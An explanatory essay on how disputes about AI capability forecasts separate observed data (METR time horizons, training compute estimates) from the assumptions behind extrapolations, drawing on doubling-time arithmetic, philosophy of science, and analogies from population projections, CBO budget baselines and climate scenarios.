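# Separating observed trends from projection assumptions in disputes about AI capabilities

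## What is measured and what the disputes are about

Research groups track how much computation developers use to train their largest AI models, how those models score on standard tests, and how long a task a model can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. Many of these figures have grown exponentially for years, and most people who argue about the future of AI accept them, at least roughly. They disagree about what will happen after the latest measurements, because any projection depends on assumptions about money, chips, research and whether the curve will keep its shape.

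Suppose that in January 2026 two people, Ana and Ben, study the same chart from METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The highest estimate, 320 minutes, is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Ana and Ben accept that estimate and every earlier one. Both want to know when the horizon will reach a month of work, or about 170 hours. That is about 32 times as long, so the horizon must double five times.

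Ana thinks the recent pace will last, with a doubling every 89 days. Five doublings then take 445 days and end in February 2027. Ben thinks the recent pace is a spurt, so he uses the doubling time from the longer record, 207 days or about seven months, and gets September 2028. For year-long tasks (2,000 hours) instead, the gap between their dates grows from nineteen months to almost three years. They may also differ on whether success half the time counts as automating anything, which would push their dates further apart even though the measured data stayed the same.

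Events since then have favoured Ana more than Ben. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) observed in April that newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend, and two of them shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. But in May METR warned on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours, which is far less than a month of work, were unreliable with its current tasks.

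Ana and Ben are invented, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors are a real case. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and use the same data and computer model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August their medians, the dates by which each sees a 50% chance, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three medians assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo reaches 90% confidence in April 2030 and Lifland in October 2070, a much wider gap than between their medians. The forecasts differ because each author enters different values into the model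 and gives different weights to its methods.

### The quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Developers often don't disclose this number, so outsiders estimate it from other facts, such as cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $61 million and assumed that a dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which gives about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch called the cost figure a tentative guess, which is easy to forget when the result is plotted on a chart.

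Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Better methods lower the requirement even when the chips stay the same. In Epoch AI's 2023 essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, the standard example is ImageNet, a test of image recognition, where by one estimate the compute needed for a fixed score halved roughly every nine months, with wide uncertainty. Some of that gain may come from tricks that work only on ImageNet, so the estimate probably overstates general progress.

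Effective compute combines the amount of compute used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer trains with four times last year's compute, and this year's methods are 2.5 times as efficient, effective compute has grown tenfold. Last year's methods would have needed ten times last year's compute to produce an equally good model. The measure is convenient because it puts both factors on one scale, but two people can agree on the total and still disagree about how much each factor contributed.

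The simplest measure of a model's capability is a benchmark score, typically the share of a fixed set of problems that the model solves. Scores are easy to compare but hard to extrapolate, because they cannot exceed 100% and because a rise from 60% to 70% may reflect a small improvement or a very large one, depending on which problems were still unsolved.

The time horizon is an attempt to measure the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long those tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then used each model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. This length is often misread as the time a model can work unattended, but AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The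 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times represent somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an expert who already knows the code.

A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so that researchers can compare models tested on different ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had measured, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. A ten-point gain would therefore mean a horizon four times as long, and steady growth in points would mean exponential growth in the horizon. The conversion is an estimate, and it is least reliable for models stronger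 than those METR has measured.

### Growth arithmetic

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at Q₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/d)

On an ordinary chart such growth looks like nothing for years and then like a wall. Horizons at 80% success went from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours in early 2026, and on an axis marked in hours all the early models would sit on the floor. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiplications, so that 1, 10 and 100 hours are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the formula shows why the curve then straightens:

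log₂ Q(t) = log₂ Q₀ + t/d

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. The shorter the doubling time, the steeper the line.

A doubling time of d days means 365/d doublings a year, so the yearly growth factor is 2^(365/d). For 89 days, that is 2^4.10, or about 17. For 207 days, it is 2^1.76, or about 3.4. The table adds a four-month doubling time for comparison.

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time for a 32-fold rise |
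|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.10 | 17× | 294× | 445 days |
| 122 days (4 months) | 2.99 | 8× | 63× | 610 days |
| 207 days | 1.76 | 3.4× | 11.5× | 1,035 days |

Even modest errors in the doubling time matter a lot, because it sits in an exponent. If the doubling time is 100 days rather than 89, the yearly growth factor drops from 17 to under 13. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes the same point about changes of pace in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), where he says that small differences in how fast things accelerate can become dramatic differences in when they happen. An error in the starting level matters much less. Philip Fox, in the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, tells policymakers to watch the slope, since it hardly matters whether the best model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That difference is indeed small, amounting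 to 37 days at Ana's pace and 86 at Ben's. His advice holds only if the trend continues, a condition he states himself.

Equal steps along a straight line on a logarithmic chart can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on the chart.

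### Who publishes what

METR produces the time horizon series. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and spending, along with the ECI. It also republishes METR's horizons, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* credits to METR's analysis, so the time horizon trend is the same measurement on both sites. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models (here, the most capable at their release) and publishes its own trends, notably in cybersecurity. It also wrote Inspect, the open-source software METR now uses to run its evaluations.

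Other bodies mainly interpret the measurements. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international panel of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence for governments. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, writes policy analysis and scenarios for its members. AI Futures uses the data series to make dated forecasts.

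AI companies hold the most detailed records and choose what to release. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot redo the analysis behind METR's conclusions.

### Where people who share the data part

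One dispute is about whether METR's chart describes real work. Naam says it does not, though he allows that it may be correct as a benchmark. From figures that the companies released, he calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment of his own, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The horizons projected from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap is expected because the company figures refer to work by people who know their own projects, while METR uses newcomers as its reference. Naam estimates that this accounts for at most a tenfold difference.

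A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so it would only delay Ana's dates by about fifteen months, without changing her slope. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. A widening gap would change the slope, but the evidence for it is a few months of data from one company.

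METR has found a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests in November to longer, more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gains continued on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

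The remaining disagreements are about whether the trend will continue. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* projects that, "if recent trends hold", AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. People who accept the same data disagree about four factors that could determine whether the trends hold.

Larger training runs cost more, and spending on them has grown faster than the world economy. That trend cannot continue indefinitely, because a training run would eventually cost several times the world's annual output. Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model therefore capped this spending as a share of world output, and the top of its 80% range for the cap was about a hundred times the bottom. Past spending could not narrow the range much, because no developer had yet come near a limit.

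Supply also limits what money can buy. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and good training text is finite. In a 2023 essay, Epoch argued that data would be less of a constraint than compute. After their weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds their caveat that their understanding had changed several times during the work and that they were not confident in the conclusion.

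Another dispute is whether the same research effort will keep producing the same gains in algorithmic efficiency, or whether the easy discoveries come early. The answer may depend on the supply of chips. Epoch AI raised the possibility that new algorithms come largely from experiments that need a lot of compute. If so, a chip shortage would slow growth in both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, the two factors of effective compute, and anyone who treats them as independent will underestimate the slowdown.

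The fourth disagreement, about AI speeding up its own development, has become the sharpest. If models make their developers more productive, progress speeds up further progress and the line on the logarithmic chart bends upwards. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without its training runs growing any faster.

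Forecasters drew different conclusions from METR's findings within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers) to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz puts the probability of that below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of such scenarios who objected that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

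## Observed data, estimates, fitted trends and the premises of an extrapolation

The claim that AI models will do a month's worth of software work by 2029 starts from records of individual runs. A run is one attempt by one model at one task, which it passes or fails. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models on 170 tasks, with about eight runs for each pairing of model and task, or about 20,000 runs in total. Getting from these records to a date takes four steps, each of which adds something the records do not contain.

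| Level | Statement | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observed data | This model failed this task on this run | The scoring program has a bug |
| Estimate | OpenAI's o3 has a 50% time horizon of 110 minutes | The test tasks happened to suit it |
| Fitted trend | Horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025 | A different period gives a different pace |
| Extrapolation | The fitted line reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 | Only by a slip in the arithmetic |
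| Forecast | AI models will do month-long software tasks in mid-2029 | The pace changes, or the test tasks are unlike real work |

### From a run to a date

Even the observed data can include assumptions. GPT-2, the oldest model in the set, could not take in enough text at once to attempt the longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on each of them without running it. They did so because GPT-3, a far stronger model, had failed them all, and they found that leaving out GPT-2's zeros made a negligible difference. The assumption looks safe, but in the data file the assumed zeros cannot be told apart from real results.

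The time horizon is the first large inference. Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to o3's passes and failures, and it crossed 50% at 110 minutes. This estimate assumes that human working time is a fair proxy for how hard a task is for an AI model, and that success falls off smoothly as that time grows. Sometimes the result is only a lower bound. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least" 16 hours because METR's tasks could not measure much longer horizons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* restates this as the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, which is the usual misreading of a time horizon, since the hours refer to human working time.

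Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons, plotted against release date. The estimate was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trusted this slope more than any single horizon because all the models faced the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise every horizon together and leave the slope almost unchanged. Fitting the line also involves choosing a period, a set of models and a shape for the trend. The models from 2024 and 2025 alone gave a shorter doubling time, but there were only seven of them.

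The date then comes from counting doublings, as Ana and Ben did. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a 91-fold rise, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, these take 1,347 days, so counting from o3's release in April 2025 gives December 2028. The published central estimate is mid-2029 because Kwa and colleagues extended the fitted line instead of starting from o3, the newest model, which lay above the line. Two people could agree on every horizon and on the doubling time and still differ by half a year because they chose different starting points.

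Extending the fitted line to 167 hours gives a date of mid-2029, but it becomes a forecast only with the added premise that new models will stay on the line. Kwa and colleagues state that their dates hold "if the trend continues" and if the results carry over to real-world tasks. Their 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (to mid-2031 in their introduction). They obtained it by recalculating the date thousands of times with slightly altered tasks, runs, models and human task times. They did not vary the future pace of progress or the resemblance between test tasks and real work, though they attributed most of their uncertainty to these two things. The interval therefore describes how precisely past results determine the line, and anyone who reads it as the uncertainty about the arrival date will be much too confident.

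### Statements that are hard to place

"Training compute grew 5x a year" describes a trend fitted mostly to estimates rather than to recorded figures. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time for frontier models from 2010 to 2024 at five to six months, or growth of 4 to 5.3 times a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from RAND, an American policy research organisation, gives four to six times. Few people would dispute that difference as a description of the past, but over five more years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by almost 7,800.

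The present tense can also make it unclear whether a claim is a fitted trend or an extrapolation. The title of a 2024 Epoch AI article, *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, is a fitted trend if it is read as a summary of past data, but it includes an extrapolation if it is read as a statement of how compute behaves in general.

When a company announces a spending plan, the observed fact is that on a certain day it said it would spend a certain sum. Such a plan is easily reported as actual spending. Sarma and colleagues write that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta "are investing" over $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, but they cite a CNBC article of February 2025 whose headline concerns what such companies "plan to spend". They treat the investment as an implicit forecast by the firms and acknowledge its weakness as evidence. The firms that invest most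 are often those that make the boldest claims about AI, so their budgets and predictions are not independent evidence. A firm may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, without believing that transformative AI is near.

Anthropic's figure that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development is an estimate based on observed data, namely the tasks and their logs. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic's own models judged how far the AI was in charge. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges difficulties with the figure, including the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work. In February the figure was under 1%. It will reach 100% before the end of 2026 if it keeps multiplying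 at the same rate, or in early 2028 if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points. Two data points are too few to choose between these assumptions.

### The premises of a standard extrapolation

Suppose somebody extends METR's trend and concludes that by mid-2029 AI models will do software work that takes a person a month. The argument has seven premises:

1. The series is right. The estimated horizons are close to the true ones, and their errors do not drift over time in a way that tilts the line.
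2. The chosen curve continues. Horizons keep doubling at the fitted pace until 2029.
3. Spending grows. Developers go on paying for larger training runs and more experiments.
4. Chips, power and data keep up. Suppliers can deliver what the developers want to buy.
5. Algorithmic gains persist. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute.
6. AI research feedback stays as assumed, and nobody deliberately halts. AI speeds up AI research by as much as the projection allows for, and no company or government stops development on purpose.
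7. The measure stands for what is claimed. A model that passes half of the month-long test tasks can also do a month of ordinary software work.

The conclusion strictly needs only three of these premises: the data series is correct, the curve continues, and the measure represents what is being claimed. The premises about spending, supply, algorithms and feedback are reasons to believe the curve will continue. They can compensate for one another, so a person may reject one and still accept the date. Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on compute could slow the trend, with better algorithms making up part of the loss. They also expected that training models specifically to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely speed it up. A failed assumption can therefore make the date earlier or later.

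The premises also differ in how far an error would move the projected date. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, the date would slip by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years. The effect of an error about what the measure represents is harder to express as a delay. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from their own code repository to both contractors and the code's maintainers, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The sample was tiny, but the horizon measures newcomers' time, so if the ratio holds, a task that takes a newcomer a month might take a maintainer nine to 33 hours, or roughly one to four working days.

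A 50% success rate may also be too low to support the claim. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, calculates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that, if the trend holds, models will reach 80% success on a task about 14 months after they reach 50%. He thinks the clear trend suggests that METR is measuring something real. But some tasks that people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI models, and AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time. He concludes that human time alone cannot account for all the improvement in what AI can do.

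### How task length turns into capability

O'Neill and colleagues offer a clear example of a missing premise. They fit a doubling time of about seven months to Kwa and colleagues' horizons at 80% success, and conclude that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". They extrapolate that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

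The arithmetic is sound, but the quantity that doubles is the length of software tasks. O'Neill and colleagues call it "task difficulty" in their chart caption and "AI capabilities" in the text. Their argument needs the premise that a model which completes software tasks twice as long is twice as capable in general, not only at software. They never state this premise. They do sensibly warn that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks, but that is a separate question. Even if METR's horizons carried over perfectly to paid software work, they would not show how many times more capable the models had become.

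The article gives a reason for doubt in a box on definitions, which reports scores from a framework that rates AI across ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%, so on that scale GPT-5 is about twice as capable. On the extrapolated scale it is 25 times as capable (5,000 divided by 200). Neither ratio is a mistake, because they compare different things, but "times more capable" means nothing unless the writer names the scale. Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks is another reason for doubt.

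A corrected version of the claim would be that, if the 2019 to 2025 trend continues, the software tasks that AI models complete with 80% success in 2030 will be about 5,000 times as long as those GPT-4 could complete. Much of the article would still hold. Its warning that policymakers underestimate exponential growth requires fast growth in something important, but not a general scale of capability.

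Journalists make the same jump. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) attributes to METR the view that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, though it later explains that METR tests models on longer and longer software tasks.

### Are data ever free of theory?

Philosophers of science have long doubted that anyone can separate data from theory cleanly. Patrick Suppes argued in *Models of Data* (1962) that scientists compare a theory with a model of the data, a tidied record that already has the form their statistics require, rather than with raw experience. In the learning experiments he discussed, the psychologist keeps the subject's responses and drops nearly everything else that happened. METR's record of passes and failures is a model of data in this sense. Some tasks yield a continuous score, and for the longest research tasks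 Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. "Passed" on those tasks therefore means "did at least as well as a typical professional in a working day", which is a judgement about what counts as success.

James Bogen and James Woodward drew a related distinction in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988). Data are the particular readings an experiment produces, and phenomena are the stable features of the world that scientists infer from them. To find the melting point of lead, for example, scientists take many thermometer readings, which scatter, and infer the melting point with the help of assumptions about the errors. On this view the individual runs are data and the steady doubling of horizons is a claimed phenomenon, so people who call the trend an observation are reporting an inference.

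Two sides in a dispute can separate data from assumptions even if all data depend on some theory, because they only need a starting point they both accept. Ana and Ben, the two readers of METR's chart, both accept the pass marks and the horizons, though the horizons are still estimates. They can start there and argue about the slope. If Ben came to think the pass marks were too generous, they would have to start again from the raw scores.

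This reply has a weakness, because two people can share a mistake. If the test tasks are unlike real work and neither person has noticed, their agreement hides the problem, and a third person who does not share their starting point has no reason to accept the result. So it helps to record who accepts a statement as well as which level it belongs to.

### Extrapolating without a list of causes

Another objection is that the list of premises is too demanding. Many trends have outlasted the arguments about what drove them. People repeatedly predicted the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, while the doubling continued. Sarma and colleagues count such cases in favour of extrapolation, along with AI scaling laws, under which a model's performance improves predictably with more compute and data. These laws have held while compute grew by several factors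 of ten.

*How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) provides better evidence about extrapolation than famous examples do. It collected past costs for 53 technologies and forecast each using only data available at the time. Its model assumed that costs change at a steady average rate with random shocks, and included no causes. The model predicted fairly well how large the forecasting errors would be. Extrapolating this way is reasonable for a trend with a long record, and an analyst with a plausible story about why growth must stop will often do worse. However, the sample may make the method look more accurate than it is, because technologies that stalled early leave short records that few people compile.

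AI also has a counterexample, a trend in training compute that did not continue. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Six more years at that pace would have multiplied it by about 2.4 million. At the pace that O'Neill and colleagues give for 2010 to 2024, compute would grow between 4,000-fold and 22,000-fold in six years. The two figures cover different sets of models, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a factor of more than a hundred.

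Extrapolating without causes replaces the assumptions about spending, supply, algorithms, feedback and deliberate halts with a single broad one, that whatever sustained the trend will continue. Sarma and colleagues write that their own analysis "largely assumes" that the present course of investment, scaling and improvement will persist. They say a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could end it. The broad assumption is easy to state and may well be more reliable than five separate guesses, but it is hard to test before the trend changes because it does not specify what to watch. The premises about measurement also remain, so even someone who fully trusts the extrapolation must show that the horizons are accurate and that they represent the ability in question.

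For example, in one of Anthropic's scenarios, AI progress stalls because the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off, or because energy and chips run short. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers this unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. But in the standard S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth continues at nine tenths of its original rate, so a doubling time of 207 days would have lengthened only to 230, which is within the 166 to 240 days that Kwa and colleagues could not rule out. A ceiling only ten times higher than the latest measurement could therefore be almost undetectable in the data so far.

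Nelson Goodman gave the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before some future date, say the end of 2026, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the first statement implies that an emerald found in 2027 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. In the same way, "horizons double every 207 days" and "horizons double every 207 days until the end of 2026 and every 414 days after that" agree on every past result but imply different horizons after 2026.

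Goodman argued that we can't dismiss the odd versions as contrived for mentioning a date, because whether a description mentions one depends on the language we start from. If "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" were our basic words, we could define "green" only by mentioning a date. He preferred "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have projected it successfully many times and have never projected "grue". Entrenchment rules out an arbitrary slowdown on New Year's Day 2027. It does not rule out serious alternatives such as the S-curve, which is also well entrenched as a description of growing populations and the spread of new products. To choose between a straight line and an S-curve that look alike so far, people need reasons from outside the series, such as a limit on the share of world output that anyone will spend on training. If they can put a figure on that limit,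 they can work out a date by which the growth in spending has to slow.

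## Projections, forecasts and scenarios

A date calculated from a spending limit holds only if the limit is real and spending keeps growing at its present rate until then. To interpret the date, readers need to know what its author claims about both conditions.

A projection is what follows if stated assumptions hold, and its author makes no claim that they will. Ana makes one when she calculates that a horizon doubling every 89 days will reach 170 hours in February 2027. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with or without a probability. If Ana adds that she expects the pace to last, or gives February 2027 a 40% chance, she has made a forecast and events can count against it. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, based on chosen assumptions. Ana could write one in which the pace lasts, software companies stop hiring beginners and universities close their programming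 courses, claiming only that these things could happen together.

### Projections that never come true

Ana's projection has the form "if A, then B", which leaves open whether A is true, so it is correct even if the pace halves next month. It would be wrong only if she had made an arithmetic error. It is still informative, because if the horizon has not reached 170 hours by the end of February 2027, the reader knows that progress was slower than she assumed. Comparing two projections that differ in one assumption also shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Ana's and Ben's dates are nineteen months apart only because they assume different doubling times.

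Some projections are worth making although nobody expects their conditions to come about at all. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, imagines a fast-growing country whose couples suddenly cut their families to about 2.2 children, just enough for each generation to replace itself. The population goes on growing for decades, because so many of its people are young and have not yet had their children. When it finally levels off, it has multiplied by

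(b × e₀) / (r × μ) × (R₀ − 1) / R₀

where b is the birth rate before the cut, e₀ is life expectancy, r is the old growth rate, μ is the average age at childbearing, and R₀ is the number of daughters per woman who would survive to replace her at the old rates. With b = 0.045, e₀ = 60, r = 0.033, μ = 29.5 and R₀ = 2.6, the factor is 1.7, which is the top of the range that Keyfitz gives for developing countries of the time. No country was going to change its habits overnight. But the result told governments that 70% more people were on the way even if family planning succeeded completely and at once.

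### Population projections and their readers

Demographers adopted the word "projection" partly to protect themselves. According to Keyfitz, they did not carefully distinguish projections from forecasts until the mid-1940s, when births rose unexpectedly and the official figures for future population proved badly wrong. Demand was too strong for the statistical agencies to stop publishing such figures, but they feared that the public would come to distrust their censuses as well. Calling the figures projections, meaning calculations from stated assumptions, protected the agencies from blame. Readers still treated the figures as forecasts, reasoning that an office would not publish figures it thought useless and must have chosen its assumptions because they were reasonable.

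Demographers project population by choosing future rates of birth, death and migration and applying them to each age group in the latest count, as the Population Reference Bureau explains. In 1982 the US Census Bureau listed its assumptions, including net immigration of 450,000 a year, but never mentioned that anyone might use the results as forecasts. The immigration figure implied that no one entered the country illegally. Keyfitz presumed that the Census Bureau did not want to accuse the Department of Justice of tolerating mass lawbreaking. An assumption can therefore be stated openly even though few people believe it. The United Nations, by contrast, presented its medium variant as the more likely course and its high and low variants as a plausible range, which is close to forecasting.

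Demographers disagreed about how fully to state a projection's assumptions. In *On Future Population*, presented in 1971 and published in 1972, Keyfitz asked forecasters to state theirs completely. The Norwegian demographer Jan Hoem (1972), in *Levels of Error in Population Forecasts*, agreed in principle but thought it excessive to publish enough for general readers to redo the whole calculation, because a modern projection uses too many rates to print. Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, still complained that readers could not even begin to work from the published assumptions to the published results. Hoem's objection about printing no longer applies, because model developers can post their code and inputs online.

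Readers can also overlook the assumptions behind an extrapolation when it appears beside recorded figures. The 1975 *Statistical Abstract of the United States* reported that the average American used 4,229 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1960 and 8,902 in 1973, and forecast 22,442 for 1990. Extending the 1960 to 1973 growth rate to 1990 gives about 23,600, so the forecast was little more than a continuation of the earlier trend. According to Keyfitz, its appearance in such a prestigious publication made it a strong argument for expanding the electric utilities. Actual use in 1990 was roughly half the forecast.

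### The budget baseline

Each year the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress a baseline that projects federal spending, revenues and deficits over the next ten years if current tax and spending laws generally stay in place. Congress uses the baseline to measure the effect of new bills, so including even the most likely new laws would defeat its purpose. Most of the rules for the baseline are set by law, and some depart from current law, as the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* points out. For example, CBO must assume that Social Security will keep paying full pensions after its trust fund runs out.

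The Congressional Budget Office dates its assumptions. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, its director, Phillip Swagel (2026), told senators that the February baseline incorporated laws in place on 14 January 2026 and, through the economic forecast, trade policy as of 20 November 2025. He also reported that higher tariffs had reduced projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 by $3.0 trillion. Readers who think the tariffs will not last therefore know which number to change and roughly by how much.

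The agency also warns against misreading. CBO (2012) describes its baselines as "not intended as a forecast of future outcomes", and the Senate Budget Committee's *Informed Budgeteer* (2001) passed on a similar reminder with the baseline of January 2001. That baseline became notorious. It showed surpluses adding up to $5.6 trillion over 2002 to 2011. Within a year CBO (2002) had cut the total to $1.6 trillion and attributed about 60% of the fall to new legislation, and the decade eventually brought a cumulative deficit of about $6 trillion. The Tax Foundation's *Digesting the Congressional Budget Office’s Latest Outlook*, written by a think tank that studies taxes, has a table headed with the question of why the projections for 2002 were "wrong". CBO's own accounting gives different answers for different years:

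| Billions of dollars | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus in the January 2001 baseline | 313 | 505 |
| Effect of new laws | −150 | −632 |
| Effect of changes in the economy | −121 | +15 |
| Technical revisions (everything else) | −201 | −137 |
| Actual balance | −158 | −248 |

The columns add up apart from rounding. Without the new laws, and ignoring any effect they had on the economy, the balance would have been a deficit of about $9 billion in 2002 and a surplus of $383 billion in 2006. The 2002 projection was therefore wrong even under its assumption of unchanged laws, since the surplus would have disappeared if Congress had done nothing. The 2006 projection missed mainly because Congress changed the laws, which is not an error in a projection that assumes they stay the same.

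CBO's baseline could be wrong even if the laws stayed as assumed, because CBO also forecasts the economy. The baseline is a conditional forecast, a claim about what will happen if a stated condition holds. If the condition fails, the forecast is hard to check unless someone estimates how much the failure mattered, as CBO does when it sorts its revisions by cause. Most published dates for advanced AI are also conditional forecasts, but nobody routinely sorts revisions to them by cause.

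### A worst case that became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is the highest of the standard greenhouse gas pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. The number refers to the extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The team that developed it called it "a scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions", but scientific and popular writing widely described it as business as usual, as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes. That phrase can mean "what would happen without new climate policy" or "what will probably happen", and people can switch from the first meaning to the second without noticing.

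In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case emissions pathway as the most likely outcome, pointing out that it would need about a fivefold rise in coal use by 2100. They objected to the label, since a high scenario has good uses. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how bad flooding could get, but the same figures would mislead an economist estimating the expected cost of floods.

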